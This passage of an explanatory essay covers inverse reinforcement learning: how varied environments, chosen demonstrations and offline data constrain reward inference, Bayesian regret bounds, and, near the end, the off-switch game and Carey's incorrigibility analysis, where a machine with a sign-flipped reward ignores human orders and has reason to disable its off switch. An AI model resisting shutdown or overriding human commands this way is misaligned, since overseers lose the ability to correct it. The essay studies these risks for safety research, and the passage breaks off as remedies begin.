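Here 200 choices is the best number to use, and the error can't fall below about 0.17 however long the record is. Recording choices more often would help, because the preference would change less between them. Knowing that the preference shifts at a steady rate would also help, because the learner could extrapolate from old choices instead of discarding them. But the estimate would then also depend on a model of how people's preferences change, and a wrong model could make it less accurate than using no model at all.

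## Whether the limit is the amount of data or the kind

Suppose a learner has watched a noisy agent take a million steps in the two rooms. R1, which rewards every step that ends in B, fits the record perfectly. So does R2, which penalises entering B and rewards leaving it. Both would fit another million steps equally well, but a few steps by the same agent with a lower discount factor would almost settle which reward it has.

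Cases like this support the claim that reward inference is limited by the kind of data, not the amount. More precisely, the claim is that once a learner knows an agent's policy in one environment, watching the agent there for longer rules out no more reward functions, and only observations under different conditions can rule out more.

In the two-room example, if R1 is true, n choices raise the logarithm of the odds of R1 against R2 by n × D on average, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the choices that the two functions predict. The amount of data is n, and its kind determines D. With β = α = 1, ending a step in B rather than A is worth 1 more under R1, whatever the discount factor γ is, and 1 − 10 × (0.9 − γ) more under R2. The last column of the table shows roughly how many choices it takes to turn even odds into 1,000 to 1.

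| Discount factor while the learner watches | Agent chooses B if R1 is true | Agent chooses B if R2 is true | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 73% | 73% | No number is enough |
| 0.89 | 73% | 71% | 6,900 |
| 0.8 | 73% | 50% | 62 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 5% | 4 |

The claim is strictly true only in the top row, where D is 0. In the second row a large dataset succeeds, although it takes about 1,700 times as many choices as in the last row. Most disagreements about whether the limit is the amount of data or the kind concern cases like the second row, where the new data differ only slightly from the old.

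### Two discount factors or two environments

Cao and colleagues prove when a second set of observations is enough. Their agents maximise causal entropy and share one reward function, which depends on the state and the action. The agents differ in their discount factors, γ and γ̃, or in their transition functions, T and T̃. The condition concerns the equation

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′),

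which has to hold for every state s and action a. Each side is a change in the reward that potential shaping could produce in one of the two environments. A solution is therefore a change that neither agent's behaviour would reveal. Setting w and w̃ to suitable constants always solves the equation, because adding a constant to every reward never affects behaviour. If at least one of w and w̃ is constant in every solution, Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing, and the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant.

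The two rooms pass this test with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. The equations for staying give 0.1 × w = 0.5 × w̃ in each room, so w̃ is a fifth of w. If w differs by d between the rooms, subtracting the moving equation from the staying equation gives 0.9d = 0.5 × 0.2d = 0.1d, so d must be 0 and w is the same in both rooms. The same argument works for any two different discount factors.

In an environment with 100 states and 10 actions, there are 1,000 equations and only 200 unknowns, so the condition usually holds if the actions have varied effects. It fails if the agent's actions never affect where it goes, since all the equations for a state are then the same.

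Cao and colleagues tested this on a random environment with 10 states and five actions. They gave the learner the agent's exact policy at a discount factor of 0.95 and ran it from six random starting points. Each time, the learner found a reward function that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but was wrong. When they added the exact policy at a discount factor of 0.25, the learner recovered the true reward up to a constant, and the remaining errors were about a tenth as large. More data of the first kind couldn't have helped, because the learner already had the exact policy.

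Nobody can set a person's discount factor, but a deadline has a similar effect. Someone with one step left has no future to plan for, so their choice reflects the immediate reward. With one step left in A, the noisy agent still moves to B 73 per cent of the time under R1, but only 0.03 per cent of the time under R2. Cao and colleagues prove that watching an agent until a deadline can determine a fixed reward function up to a constant, if the agent can reach every state and its actions have varied enough effects.

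The learner also has to know what each final state is worth to the agent. If an agent that pursues R2 also gets 10 for finishing in B, it behaves exactly like one that pursues R1 and gets nothing at the end. People's lives usually continue after a deadline, so a learner would often be unsure of this final value.

Changing only the environment can also reveal less than the theorem suggests. The jammed door separated R1 from R2 only because the rewards depended on the room and the action, so R2 gave a reward of 10 for pushing at the door. If the reward depends on where the step ends, pushing at a jammed door counts as staying in B, and the two functions again have the same best policies. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999, as Cao and colleagues note, that shaping a reward of this kind leaves the best policies unchanged under every transition function. No collection of environments with the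 same discount factor can then reveal the shaping, but the shaping does no harm to a machine that keeps that discount factor.

New environments do reveal how a reward is divided between outcomes. Watching the gamble at 50/50 odds and again at 90/10 gives two equations for its two rewards. An action with more outcomes needs one set of odds for each possible outcome.

### Letting the learner choose the situations

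If the learner can design the environments, it needs surprisingly few. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state. They separate two kinds of ambiguity. The first is the harmless choice of a scale and a constant for the rewards. The second comes from the experiment, which may be too uninformative to separate two functions that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Their method removes the second kind in two stages:

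1. It finds the best and worst states with a knockout tournament. For each pair of states, the agent can stay where it is or switch to the other, and its choice shows which it prefers. One environment can contain many pairs at once.
2. It measures every other state against those two. The agent chooses between staying in the state for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds of the gamble after each choice, halving the range of rewards that the state could have.

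The number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error on a scale from 0 to 1. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough, but the learner sees the agent's choice in all 100 states of each one, or about 2,000 choices in total. This estimate is for an agent that never makes mistakes. With a noisy agent, every comparison would need repeating, especially the close ones.

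Experimenters usually can't send a subject from any state to any other, so Amin and Singh also consider a learner that picks from a limited list of environments. Their greedy algorithm chooses the environment that is guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of the remaining reward functions. If the best strategy is guaranteed to eliminate a volume V with n environments, the greedy algorithm comes within ε of V after n × ln(V/ε) environments.

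They tried an approximate version on simulated agents in 10-by-10 mazes, where the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The table gives the largest error in any square's reward, averaged over 20 runs.

| What the learner saw | Largest error |
|---|---|
| One maze, with the best single-maze method tried | More than 5 |
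| 25 mazes, with the better of two random selections | 0.97 |
| 16 mazes chosen by the greedy algorithm | 0.97 |
| 25 mazes chosen by the greedy algorithm | 0.27 |

The learner was given the agent's complete policy in each maze, so the top row shows the best result from unlimited observation of one maze. Varying the maze at random removed most of the error, and choosing the mazes deliberately removed most of the rest. The test favoured the learner in one respect, because the learner was biased towards reward functions with few non-zero values and 94 of the maze's 100 squares were worth nothing.

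*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a setting closer to that of a household robot. A person has a fixed reward function that covers concerns such as health, money and moral principles. Each task adds its own reward, which the robot is given. If the robot can choose the tasks, the number of demonstrations it needs grows with log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states. It does this by adding a reward or penalty to each state and adjusting that amount until the person's choice changes.

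If somebody else chooses the tasks, the robot may never identify the reward. The same task could come up every day, which would take it back to the ordinary IRL problem. But then it could simply copy the person's first demonstration. So Amin and colleagues count mistakes instead, meaning tasks on which the robot falls short by more than ε and the person has to show it what to do. Each mistake rules out a large part of the remaining candidates, and the total is at most

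2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε),

where d is the number of unknown reward values. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,065 mistakes, however many million tasks the robot faces and whatever order they come in. They also prove that an adversary who picks the tasks can force a number of mistakes proportional to d × log(1/ε). If the person demonstrates single trajectories instead of complete policies, the upper bound grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

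This bound is awkward for safety because it limits how many mistakes the robot makes, but not when they happen or how bad each one is. Even after 10,000 familiar tasks without a mistake, the robot may still make more, because those tasks may have taught it nothing about the next one. The person also has to notice each mistake, which is easier when the robot is parking a car than when it is planning a city.

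Amin and colleagues also examine an intermediate case, where the environment is fixed but the robot can choose the task rewards. What the robot can learn then depends on a diversity score. They describe each policy by the time it spends in each state, and the score measures how much the policies vary in the direction where they vary least. The guaranteed bound on the robot's error is inversely proportional to this score. If warmth and food are always together in the mouse's nest, no policy changes one without the other. The score is then 0, and the robot can't separate the value of warmth from the value of food by choosing different tasks.

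### Several imperfect demonstrators

Variety can also come from the people demonstrating. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that none of the demonstrators is optimal but that the learner knows the most that each could fall short of the optimum. If a demonstrator falls at most 5 per cent short, the learner can discard every reward function under which they would fall further short. It keeps the functions that pass this test for all the demonstrators, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

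Their paper gives a simple condition that guarantees the set of remaining reward functions will shrink. Suppose the earlier demonstrators used 50 combinations of state and action, and a newcomer spends 10 per cent of the time on other combinations. One reward function still in the set divides the reward equally among those 50 combinations, so people get the most reward by doing what the earlier demonstrators did. Under this function the newcomer falls short by 0.1/50 = 0.002, on a scale where all the rewards add up to 1. If the newcomer is known to be closer to optimal than that, the learner can discard the function. A newcomer who uses only the same 50 combinations can't meet this condition, though using them in different proportions can sometimes shrink the set too.

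Kim and colleagues tested the idea on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden portals. Each simulated demonstrator knew about only one portal, so adding people increased the variety of their knowledge but not their skill. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy appeared to fall short under the recovered reward:

| Method | One demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Intersecting the sets | 0.389 | 0.043 |
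| Maximum entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum entropy method barely improved with the same additional data. It gave high reward to whatever the demonstrators did often, and most of them ignored most of the portals. Varied data therefore help only a learner whose assumptions let it use them. A smaller test with a language model showed the same pattern. Each of five demonstrators could use one arithmetic tool correctly. With one demonstrator, the learned score was higher for a fully correct answer than for a nearly correct one in 64 per cent of cases, and this rose to 75 per cent with all five.

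Two things weaken this as evidence on whether the kind of data matters more than the amount. Each demonstrator contributed 100 trajectories, so adding demonstrators for variety also raised the total from 100 to 2,000, and no run gave the learner 2,000 trajectories from a single demonstrator. The method also depends on the declared limits. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them when they are unknown, but a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward. An examiner might supply a sensible limit for driving, but it is hard to see who could certify that someone lives within 5 per cent of the optimum by their own values.

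### Demonstrations chosen to teach

A single demonstrator can also reveal much more by choosing what to show. Suppose a traveller will pay up to £40 to save an hour. On 100 routes, a faster train costs between £1 and £100 per hour saved, in whole pounds. On her own commute, the price is £30. If she is an optimal agent, watching her take the faster train on 1,000 mornings shows only that an hour is worth at least £30 to her.

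If she wants to teach the learner, she needs only two demonstrations, paying on the £40 route and declining on the £41 route. These imply what she would do on the other 98 routes, so they carry as much information as her complete policy. A learner that watched her on randomly chosen routes would need about 150 observations, on average, to see both.

In their 2019 work on machine teaching, Brown and Niekum generalized this to the problem of finding the smallest set of demonstrations that determines the demonstrator's reward as precisely as the complete policy would. They treated it as a covering problem, in which each demonstration rules out some reward functions and the teacher looks for a small set that rules out all the reward functions the complete policy would. They also designed an IRL algorithm that assumes demonstrations are informative and so learns more from each one.

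Teaching reduces the number of observations a learner needs, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity that would remain after the learner had seen everything. The traveller's value for an hour could still be anywhere from £40 to £41. Narrowing that range would require a new route at, say, £40.50, which would change the environment. A teacher also has to know her own reward well enough to find the revealing cases, which is plausible for train fares but much less so for values that people discover only when they face a hard choice.

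### Datasets that nobody can extend

Many learners have only a fixed record of behaviour, without a teacher or an experimenter. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, point out that even an infinite record may not identify the feasible reward set. To test whether the observed behaviour is optimal under some reward function, the learner must compare it with the alternatives. This requires knowing where the alternatives lead, which the learner can't find out for actions that nobody in the record took.

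Suppose the kitchen contains a second coffee machine that nobody has used. One candidate reward function gives 5 for drinking coffee and −1 for using either machine. If the second machine never jams, using it would be worth −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, compared with 3.05 for the old machine. An optimal owner with these rewards would have switched, so the candidate doesn't fit. The candidate does fit if the second machine always jams, and we can't tell from the record how often it jams because nobody has used it.

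Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the feasible set with two sets that a learner can estimate. The smaller contains only the reward functions that are certain to fit, wherever the unseen actions lead. The larger contains every function that might fit. In the kitchen they differ as follows:

| Candidate reward function | In the smaller set | In the larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking 5, first machine −1, second machine −10 | Yes | Yes |
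| Drinking 5, either machine −1 | No | Yes |
| Drinking 5, either machine −1, leaving 4 | No | No |

If the goal is only to find some reward function under which the owner's behaviour is optimal, the learner can safely choose one from the smaller set. But every function in that set makes the second machine unattractive even if it works perfectly, and the owner may never have noticed that machine. A safety guarantee has to hold for every function in the larger set, and observing more mornings with the first machine won't shrink that set.

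A different kind of record would narrow the range of possible rewards. Lazzati and colleagues allow for a second dataset, from somebody who explores more widely than the person whose goals the learner wants to infer. For example, the record of a visitor who presses buttons at random shows whether the second machine works, though it shows nothing about what the owner wants. Knowing whether the machine works can settle whether the owner's rewards could be 5 and −1.

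When the data include every relevant action, the amount needed depends on coverage. One measure of coverage is the probability of the rarest relevant combination of state and action in the data. If that combination occurs once in 1,000 trajectories and the learner needs 400 examples of it, the learner needs about 400,000 trajectories. Another measure, often called the coverage coefficient, compares the data with a policy that the machine might follow. It is the largest ratio, across all combinations, of a combination's frequency under that policy to its frequency in the data. If the machine would spend half its time on a combination that makes up 0.1 per cent of the data, the coefficient is at least 500. In typical bounds, the amount of data required grows in proportion to this coefficient, which is infinite if the data leave out something the machine would do.

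### Adding measurements from the brain

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, the 2024 roadmap, argues that the available data are of the wrong kind. Laboratory tasks usually isolate a single mechanism, such as how an animal learns which of two spouts gives water. Combining the results of many such tasks doesn't explain how an animal trades off water, safety and curiosity when all three matter. The roadmap proposes recording naturalistic behaviour together with neural reward signals.

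Neural data could reveal the value the agent assigns to each state, which behaviour does not. If a recording showed those values, even roughly, we could infer the reward from them and the policy. Under R1 the agent values the two rooms equally, while under R2 it values B by 10 more than A, so a crude measurement would distinguish R1 from R2, which no number of observed steps could do.

How much a recording adds depends on what the signal represents. If dopamine encodes reward prediction error, the signal equals the true reward plus a potential-based shaping term, as the coffee drinker's case showed. A recording could then show how the agent divides reward between outcomes. For someone whose reward from a gamble is either 100 or −98, the signal would be large and either positive or negative when the gamble resolves, but for someone whose reward is 1 either way, it would be the same for both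 outcomes.

But a prediction error averaged over outcomes may add no information to the behaviour data. In Cao and colleagues' formulas for the maximum causal entropy agent, the expected prediction error for an action is α log π(a | s), which a learner can already calculate from how often the agent takes that action in state s. So even a perfect recording of this signal would not help distinguish R1 from R2. Researchers would have to find a signal of value itself and establish its units.

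The roadmap's preference for naturalistic behaviour is also in tension with the results on chosen environments. In natural settings, warmth, food and safety tend to occur together, whereas an experiment can vary them separately. Naturalistic records are better for finding out what an animal cares about, including things no experimenter thought to test, but they are a poor substitute for then running an experiment to measure how much it cares about each.

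### What large datasets still contribute

The argument for collecting more data is that real records vary, and a larger record usually covers more people, places and years. The trips used to train the Google Maps model include closed roads, bad weather and thousands of street layouts, each of which is a new environment that researchers did not have to design.

A learner that cannot stage rare situations also needs a large volume of data to observe them. If a situation comes up in one of every 10,000 observations, the learner needs about 30,000 observations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and once is seldom enough. If a preference as weak as the one in the earlier example, which took 380 choices to identify, showed only in the rare situation, identifying it would take 3.8 million observations, whereas an experimenter who could set the situation up would need 380.

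Collecting more data adds variety, but slowly. Suppose each kind of situation is half as common as the one before. Doubling the dataset then adds about one new kind, so a million observations cover roughly 20 kinds and a billion cover roughly 30. Some records barely vary however long they run, such as those of Danish car sales, where taxes are constantly high.

When the total number of choices is fixed, observing more situations leaves fewer choices for each. With 3,800 choices, a learner can observe 10 unrelated situations 380 times each and detect a difference in reward of 0.2 in every one. With 100 situations, it sees each 38 times and can reliably detect only differences of about 0.63 or more. The learner can reduce this loss of precision by making another assumption about the reward, that the situations share features, so that evidence about the value of time on one route also applies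 to the others.

The kind of data limits how far ambiguity about reward can be resolved, but the amount still matters. We probably lack both the amount and the kind of data needed to infer a person's values. Behaviour in familiar situations is plentiful but adds little new information, while situations that would distinguish between plausible sets of values are rare, and people may face them only once.

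### Errors that survive varied data

Some errors remain in every environment. D is 0 in every possible experiment for Nina and her mirror image, who wants to lose and plans backwards. All the identification results above avoid this problem by assuming the behavioural model.

They also assume that the reward stays the same while the conditions change. If it doesn't, variety can make the resulting error worse. Suppose a patient person, with a discount factor of 0.9, gets 1 for each step that ends in B, while an impatient person, with a discount factor of 0.5, gets −3 for each such step. The first chooses B 73 per cent of the time and the second 5 per cent. A learner that knows both discount factors but assumes the two people have the same reward will recover R2, up to a constant. R2 fits both records exactly, although neither person is penalised by 8 for entering B or rewarded with 10 for leaving.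 A learner with only the patient person's record could at least have kept R1 as a candidate.

Varied data can expose a wrong assumption, even if the learner can't tell from them which one is wrong. Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for the possibility that no reward function fits both agents. Suppose the commuter who believes that the short route is closed hears on the radio that it has reopened, and switches to it. Her preference for the long route appears to vanish, although the road hasn't changed. No fixed reward for the two routes explains both periods if the learner assumes that she always knew which roads were open. The learner might then correct its model of her beliefs, but it could explain her behaviour equally well by concluding that she likes driving on roads that the radio has mentioned.

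Researchers also have no way to observe what people would do in some situations. No person has ever had the speed, reach or knowledge of a very capable machine, and researchers cannot ethically stage disasters to see how people weigh one terrible outcome against another. They can describe such situations and ask people what they would want, but the answers are another kind of evidence, and using them requires a model of how people answer hypothetical questions.

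### Direct comparisons of variety and volume

The evidence that variety matters more than volume comes mostly from theorems and from simulations where the learner has the exact policy. Cao and colleagues' random environment and Amin and Singh's mazes show what variety adds when the amount of data is effectively infinite. They can't show whether, when data is limited, it is better to collect more demonstrations or more varied ones. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour come closer with their windy grid, where they varied both the number of demonstrations and how much the two training environments differed. But their agents were also simulated, and behaved as the learner assumed.

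No comparable experiment on people or animals seems to exist. Such an experiment would hold the total number of choices constant, spread them over 1, 10 or 100 situations, and test the inferred rewards in a new situation. Paying people in lottery tickets, as Filan suggested, would give the experimenter a known reward to check the inferred one against.

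## What can be guaranteed while the reward stays uncertain

A learner that can't tell which of several reward functions is true can still take all of them into account. Bayesian IRL does this by giving each one a probability. As in Ramachandran and Amir's method, it multiplies the prior probability of each reward function, P(R), by the likelihood, P(D | R), which is the probability of the observed behaviour D if R is true. The result is the posterior

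P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R),

which the learner rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The likelihood is the product of the Boltzmann-rational probabilities of all the observed actions.

Suppose there are only two possible reward functions, equally likely at first, and the learner watches a person choose between a left and a right path. The left path is worth 1 more under reward 1, the right path is worth 1 more under reward 2, and β is 1. Each left turn multiplies the odds in favour of reward 1 by about 2.7. After three left turns in a row, the odds are 20 to 1, which puts reward 1 at about 95 per cent. A machine must now choose between two actions that the person has never faced:

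| | Value under reward 1 (95%) | Value under reward 2 (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10 | −1,000 | −40.5 |
| Action B | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A machine that optimises the most probable reward function picks A. A machine that averages over both reward functions picks B, because a 5 per cent chance of losing 1,000 outweighs a likely gain of 5. A has the higher average only if the probability of reward 2 is below 5/1,010, or about 0.5 per cent. Six left turns in a row would lower the probability of reward 2 to 0.25 per cent.

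### Bounds that cover most of the probability

A noisy agent could produce any behaviour under either reward function, so a strict guarantee would have to cover both, and the bound on A's regret would stay at 1,005 after any number of left turns. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settle for a bound that covers most of the posterior probability. Their method works for any policy:

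1. Draw a large number N of reward functions from the posterior. (They use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard way of sampling from a distribution that is hard to calculate directly.)
2. Calculate the policy's regret under each of them.
3. Sort the regrets and report one near the top of the list.

The method estimates the value at risk at level α, the smallest number that the regret stays at or below with posterior probability α. To allow for sampling error, it reports the regret at position

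k = Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½,

rounded up, where z is 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence. With 10,000 samples and α = 0.95, this is the 9,536th smallest regret instead of the 9,500th. The 95 per cent confidence refers only to the sampling in the first step. It doesn't cover the possibility that the posterior itself is wrong.

Value at risk also ignores how bad the excluded cases are. After a fourth left turn, reward 1 has a probability of 98.2 per cent:

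| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | −8.2 | 5 |
| 95% value at risk of the regret | 0 | 5 |
| 99% value at risk of the regret | 1,005 | 5 |

At the 95 per cent level, A looks perfect because the catastrophe falls within the 5 per cent that the bound leaves out. Brown and Niekum say that α should depend on how catastrophic a failure could be, and mention an alternative, conditional value at risk, which is the average regret over the worst cases. For the worst 5 per cent, it is 362 for A and 5 for B.

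They tested the bound on 200 random 9-by-9 grids, with eight types of terrain whose rewards the learner had to infer from a simulated demonstrator who never made mistakes. In one comparison, the policies came from Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm, and the rival was an older bound by Syed and Schapire:

| Average bound on regret | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Bounds that held |
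|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% value at risk | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 99% value at risk | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

No policy in these grids can have a regret above 10, so the older bound is useless at these sample sizes. Lowering it to 0.94 would take 23,146 demonstrations.

In a driving simulation, the learner saw one 100-step demonstration in which the driver changed lanes at random but never collided. The 95 per cent value at risk was 0.85 for a careful policy that preferred the right-hand lane, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars, and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A worst-case bound compared how often each policy and the demonstrator used each lane or collided. It ranked the careful policy last because that policy used the lanes differently from the demonstrator.

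Brown and Niekum also used value at risk to choose a policy. A demonstration on a small grid showed that red squares were worse than white ones, but not by how much. The best policy under the most likely reward function crossed some red squares, while the one that minimised the 99 per cent value at risk avoided them.

### Faster inference from comparisons

Ordinary Bayesian IRL is slow because the learner has to solve a planning problem for every reward function it considers. For an Atari game, that would take more than 10 hours each time. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid this by using comparisons between recorded games. The Boltzmann rule, applied to the total rewards of two recordings, gives the probability of preferring one to the other, and the learner can calculate it without planning. A neural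 network first learns to summarise each screen as 64 features, and the reward is a weighted sum of these features. With 66 comparisons, a laptop could draw 100,000 reward functions from the posterior in about five minutes.

The method computes a lower bound on a policy's total reward. For each sampled set of weights w, it calculates the expected total w · Φ, where Φ is the expected sum of each feature over a game. The bound is the 5th percentile of these totals.

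| Game | Policy | Average predicted total | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Best partly trained policy | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout | Best partly trained policy | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout | Optimises the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |

Doing nothing in Beam Rider keeps the game running for almost 100,000 steps, so it looks excellent under a reward function that gives a little for each step. As with action A, looking only at the most favourable reward functions would miss a large possible loss. Here the average would miss it too, but the 5th percentile shows it.

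The bound is less helpful in Breakout, where it ranks the policy with the highest score last. Brown and colleagues think this is because the best recording scored only 32, so the comparisons contained no evidence about play as good as this policy's. The bound can't distinguish an unfamiliar policy that is excellent from one that is terrible. They then added one recording of the high-scoring policy, ranked above the original 12, and one of a policy that does nothing, ranked below them. The 5th percentile rose to 289 for the high-scoring policy and fell to −13.5 for the idle one. The low bound had shown where more comparisons were needed, but the experimenters supplied them using the true scores, as they had for the original recordings.

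### Deciding when the demonstrations are enough

A robot can also use these bounds to decide when to stop asking for demonstrations. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide a policy's regret by the regret of acting at random:

normalised regret = (V\* − V(π)) / (V\* − V(random)),

where V is the expected total reward and V\* is the highest possible. A value of 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than random. The robot stops when the 95 per cent value at risk of this quantity falls below a threshold that the user has chosen.

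In simulated grid and driving tasks, the rule was nearly always right about whether the true regret was below the threshold. A simpler rule, which stops after several consecutive demonstrations leave the policy unchanged, was much less accurate. Trinh and colleagues point out that a stable policy may only mean that those demonstrations contained similar information. On the same kind of grid, Abbeel and Ng's theoretical bound would require 1.6 million demonstrations to guarantee a normalised regret of 0.1, whereas the new bound came close to zero after five or six demonstrations on a 5-by-5 grid.

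If someone already has a safe policy, the robot can aim for the weaker guarantee that its own policy is better than the safe one by some percentage. This rule was also accurate in simulation, but became more cautious as the required improvement increased.

Eleven people then taught a simulated robot in the grid and driving tasks, with a threshold of 0.3. The robot stopped after seeing demonstrations in 22 to 25 per cent of the states, compared with 45 to 69 per cent under two simpler rules. People rated its policies slightly higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 14 per cent of their demonstrations in the grid and 8 per cent in the driving task were suboptimal.

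In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the robot uses Brown and Niekum's bound to find where its policy might lose the most reward, and requests a demonstration there. Trinh and colleagues added this to their method, which reduced the proportion of states the robot needed to see by about 13 per cent.

### How a wrong model breaks the bound

These are bounds on regret under the posterior, so they are only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Brown and Niekum assume a uniform prior and leave the effect of other priors to future work. However much data is collected, the choice of prior still matters for reward functions that predict the same behaviour.

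All three methods also treat the reward as a weighted sum of given or learned features. If the demonstrator cares about something these features leave out, the true reward function has zero prior probability, and no amount of data can raise it.

The scale of the rewards is another assumption, which Brown and Niekum set by making the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. Scale can decide the outcome. If reward 2 made A worth −1 and B worth 0.005, the person would still prefer B under reward 2, but with a 95 per cent probability on reward 1, the average would now favour A.

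The behavioural model matters most for safety. Suppose reward 2 is true, but the person turns left every day because they wrongly believe that the path on the right is flooded. The learner assumes the person knows it is clear. After six left turns, the learner assigns reward 2 a probability of 0.25 per cent, which is below the 0.5 per cent threshold, so the machine takes action A. The calculated 99 per cent value at risk is 0, but the actual regret is 1,005. After 20 left turns, the probability assigned to reward 2 falls to about 2 in a billion.

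A demonstration-sufficiency test would fail in the same way with the commuter who thinks the short route is closed. Given enough trips, the bound on the machine's normalised regret would fall to 0, but the true normalised regret of always sending her the long way is 2, twice that of choosing her route by coin toss.

Overestimating how reliably the person chooses is dangerous when there are few observations. With β set to 10, a single left turn multiplies the odds in favour of reward 1 by about 22,000. If reward 2 is true and β is really 1, there is a 27 per cent chance that the person's first turn is a mistaken left, which alone would lead the machine to take A. More data would correct this error, since the person turns right more often than left, but it would strengthen the false conclusion about the flooded path.

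Brown and Niekum found the same problem in their grids when the demonstrator took a random action 20 per cent of the time. The bounds were highly accurate with β between 1 and 10, but often fell below the true regret with β at 50. Trinh and colleagues' robot stopped too early less than 5 per cent of the time as long as fewer than about 20 per cent of the demonstrations were suboptimal. These tests are evidence of robustness to random mistakes, but not to a mistake made every time, like that of the person who believes in the flood.

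### Letting a human switch the machine off

If a machine can't learn any more about the reward, it can replace all the candidate rewards with their average, and its uncertainty has no effect on what it does. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study what changes when a human can still provide information.

They start from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now often called an assistance game, which they introduced earlier that year. The machine tries to maximise the human's reward without knowing what it is, and treats the human's behaviour as evidence of that reward. The framework assumes that people's values form a utility function, which Spizzirri (2026) disputes in *The Specification Trap*. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) contrasts this framework with two other ways to stop a machine resisting shutdown. One adjusts the machine's reward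 so that it is indifferent to shutdown, and the other has it act as if shutdown will never happen.

In an assistance game, the human can also try to teach the assistant their goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows why taking the best action may not be enough to reveal that goal. Suppose an action is the only best one under the true goal, but one of two equally good actions under another. A perfectly rational person with the other goal would take it half the time. If the two goals start out equally likely, seeing the action raises the probability of the true goal to only 67 per cent.

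In the off-switch game, the machine is considering an action with an unknown value U to the human. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait while the human decides whether to allow the action or switch the machine off. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is better than the best alternative by the smaller of two amounts:

P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] and P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0],

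where E is the machine's expectation. The first is what the machine would give up by switching itself off, and the second is what it would risk by acting. Neither can be negative, and both are positive if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. Such a machine has a reason to leave its off switch working.

The table applies this to action A when action B is unavailable. The last column gives the error rate above which waiting is no longer best, assuming the person makes the wrong decision equally often under both rewards.

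| Probability of reward 1 | Act immediately | Wait for a human who never errs | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −40.5 | 9.5 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 8.99 | 9.99 | 9.1% |
| 99.999% | 9.9899 | 9.9999 | 0.1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The more certain the machine is, the less it gains by waiting and the fewer human mistakes it can tolerate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. For a machine whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the advantage of waiting is

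σ² × s − |μ| × c,

where s is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and c is the probability that the human overrules the machine's best guess. A human whose decisions have nothing to do with U has an s of 0, so the machine has no reason to wait. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any distribution of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

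Programmers could make the machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this would make it less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from. They also point out that the human's decision is the only source of information in their game. With another source, possibly a large record of human behaviour, the machine might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

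### Errors that the machine does not suspect

The off-switch result assumes that the machine's beliefs about the reward are correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when they aren't. Suppose a programming error changes the sign of the large number in reward 2, so that the machine thinks A is worth either 10 or 1,000. When the human orders it to stop, it may revise its estimate of which reward is true, but A is worth taking under both. The machine therefore has nothing to gain by waiting, and if the human might make a mistake, the machine has a reason to disable the switch.

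In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. The human knows which value is correct and tells the machine what to do. There is a 10 per cent chance that the machine's code contains a sign error that turns −50 into 54. A faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the human orders, so the human loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases, or 2.5 on average. The human never gains more than 2, so the average result is negative whatever the human does, even if there is an off switch that the machine can ignore.

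Carey then tries several remedies:

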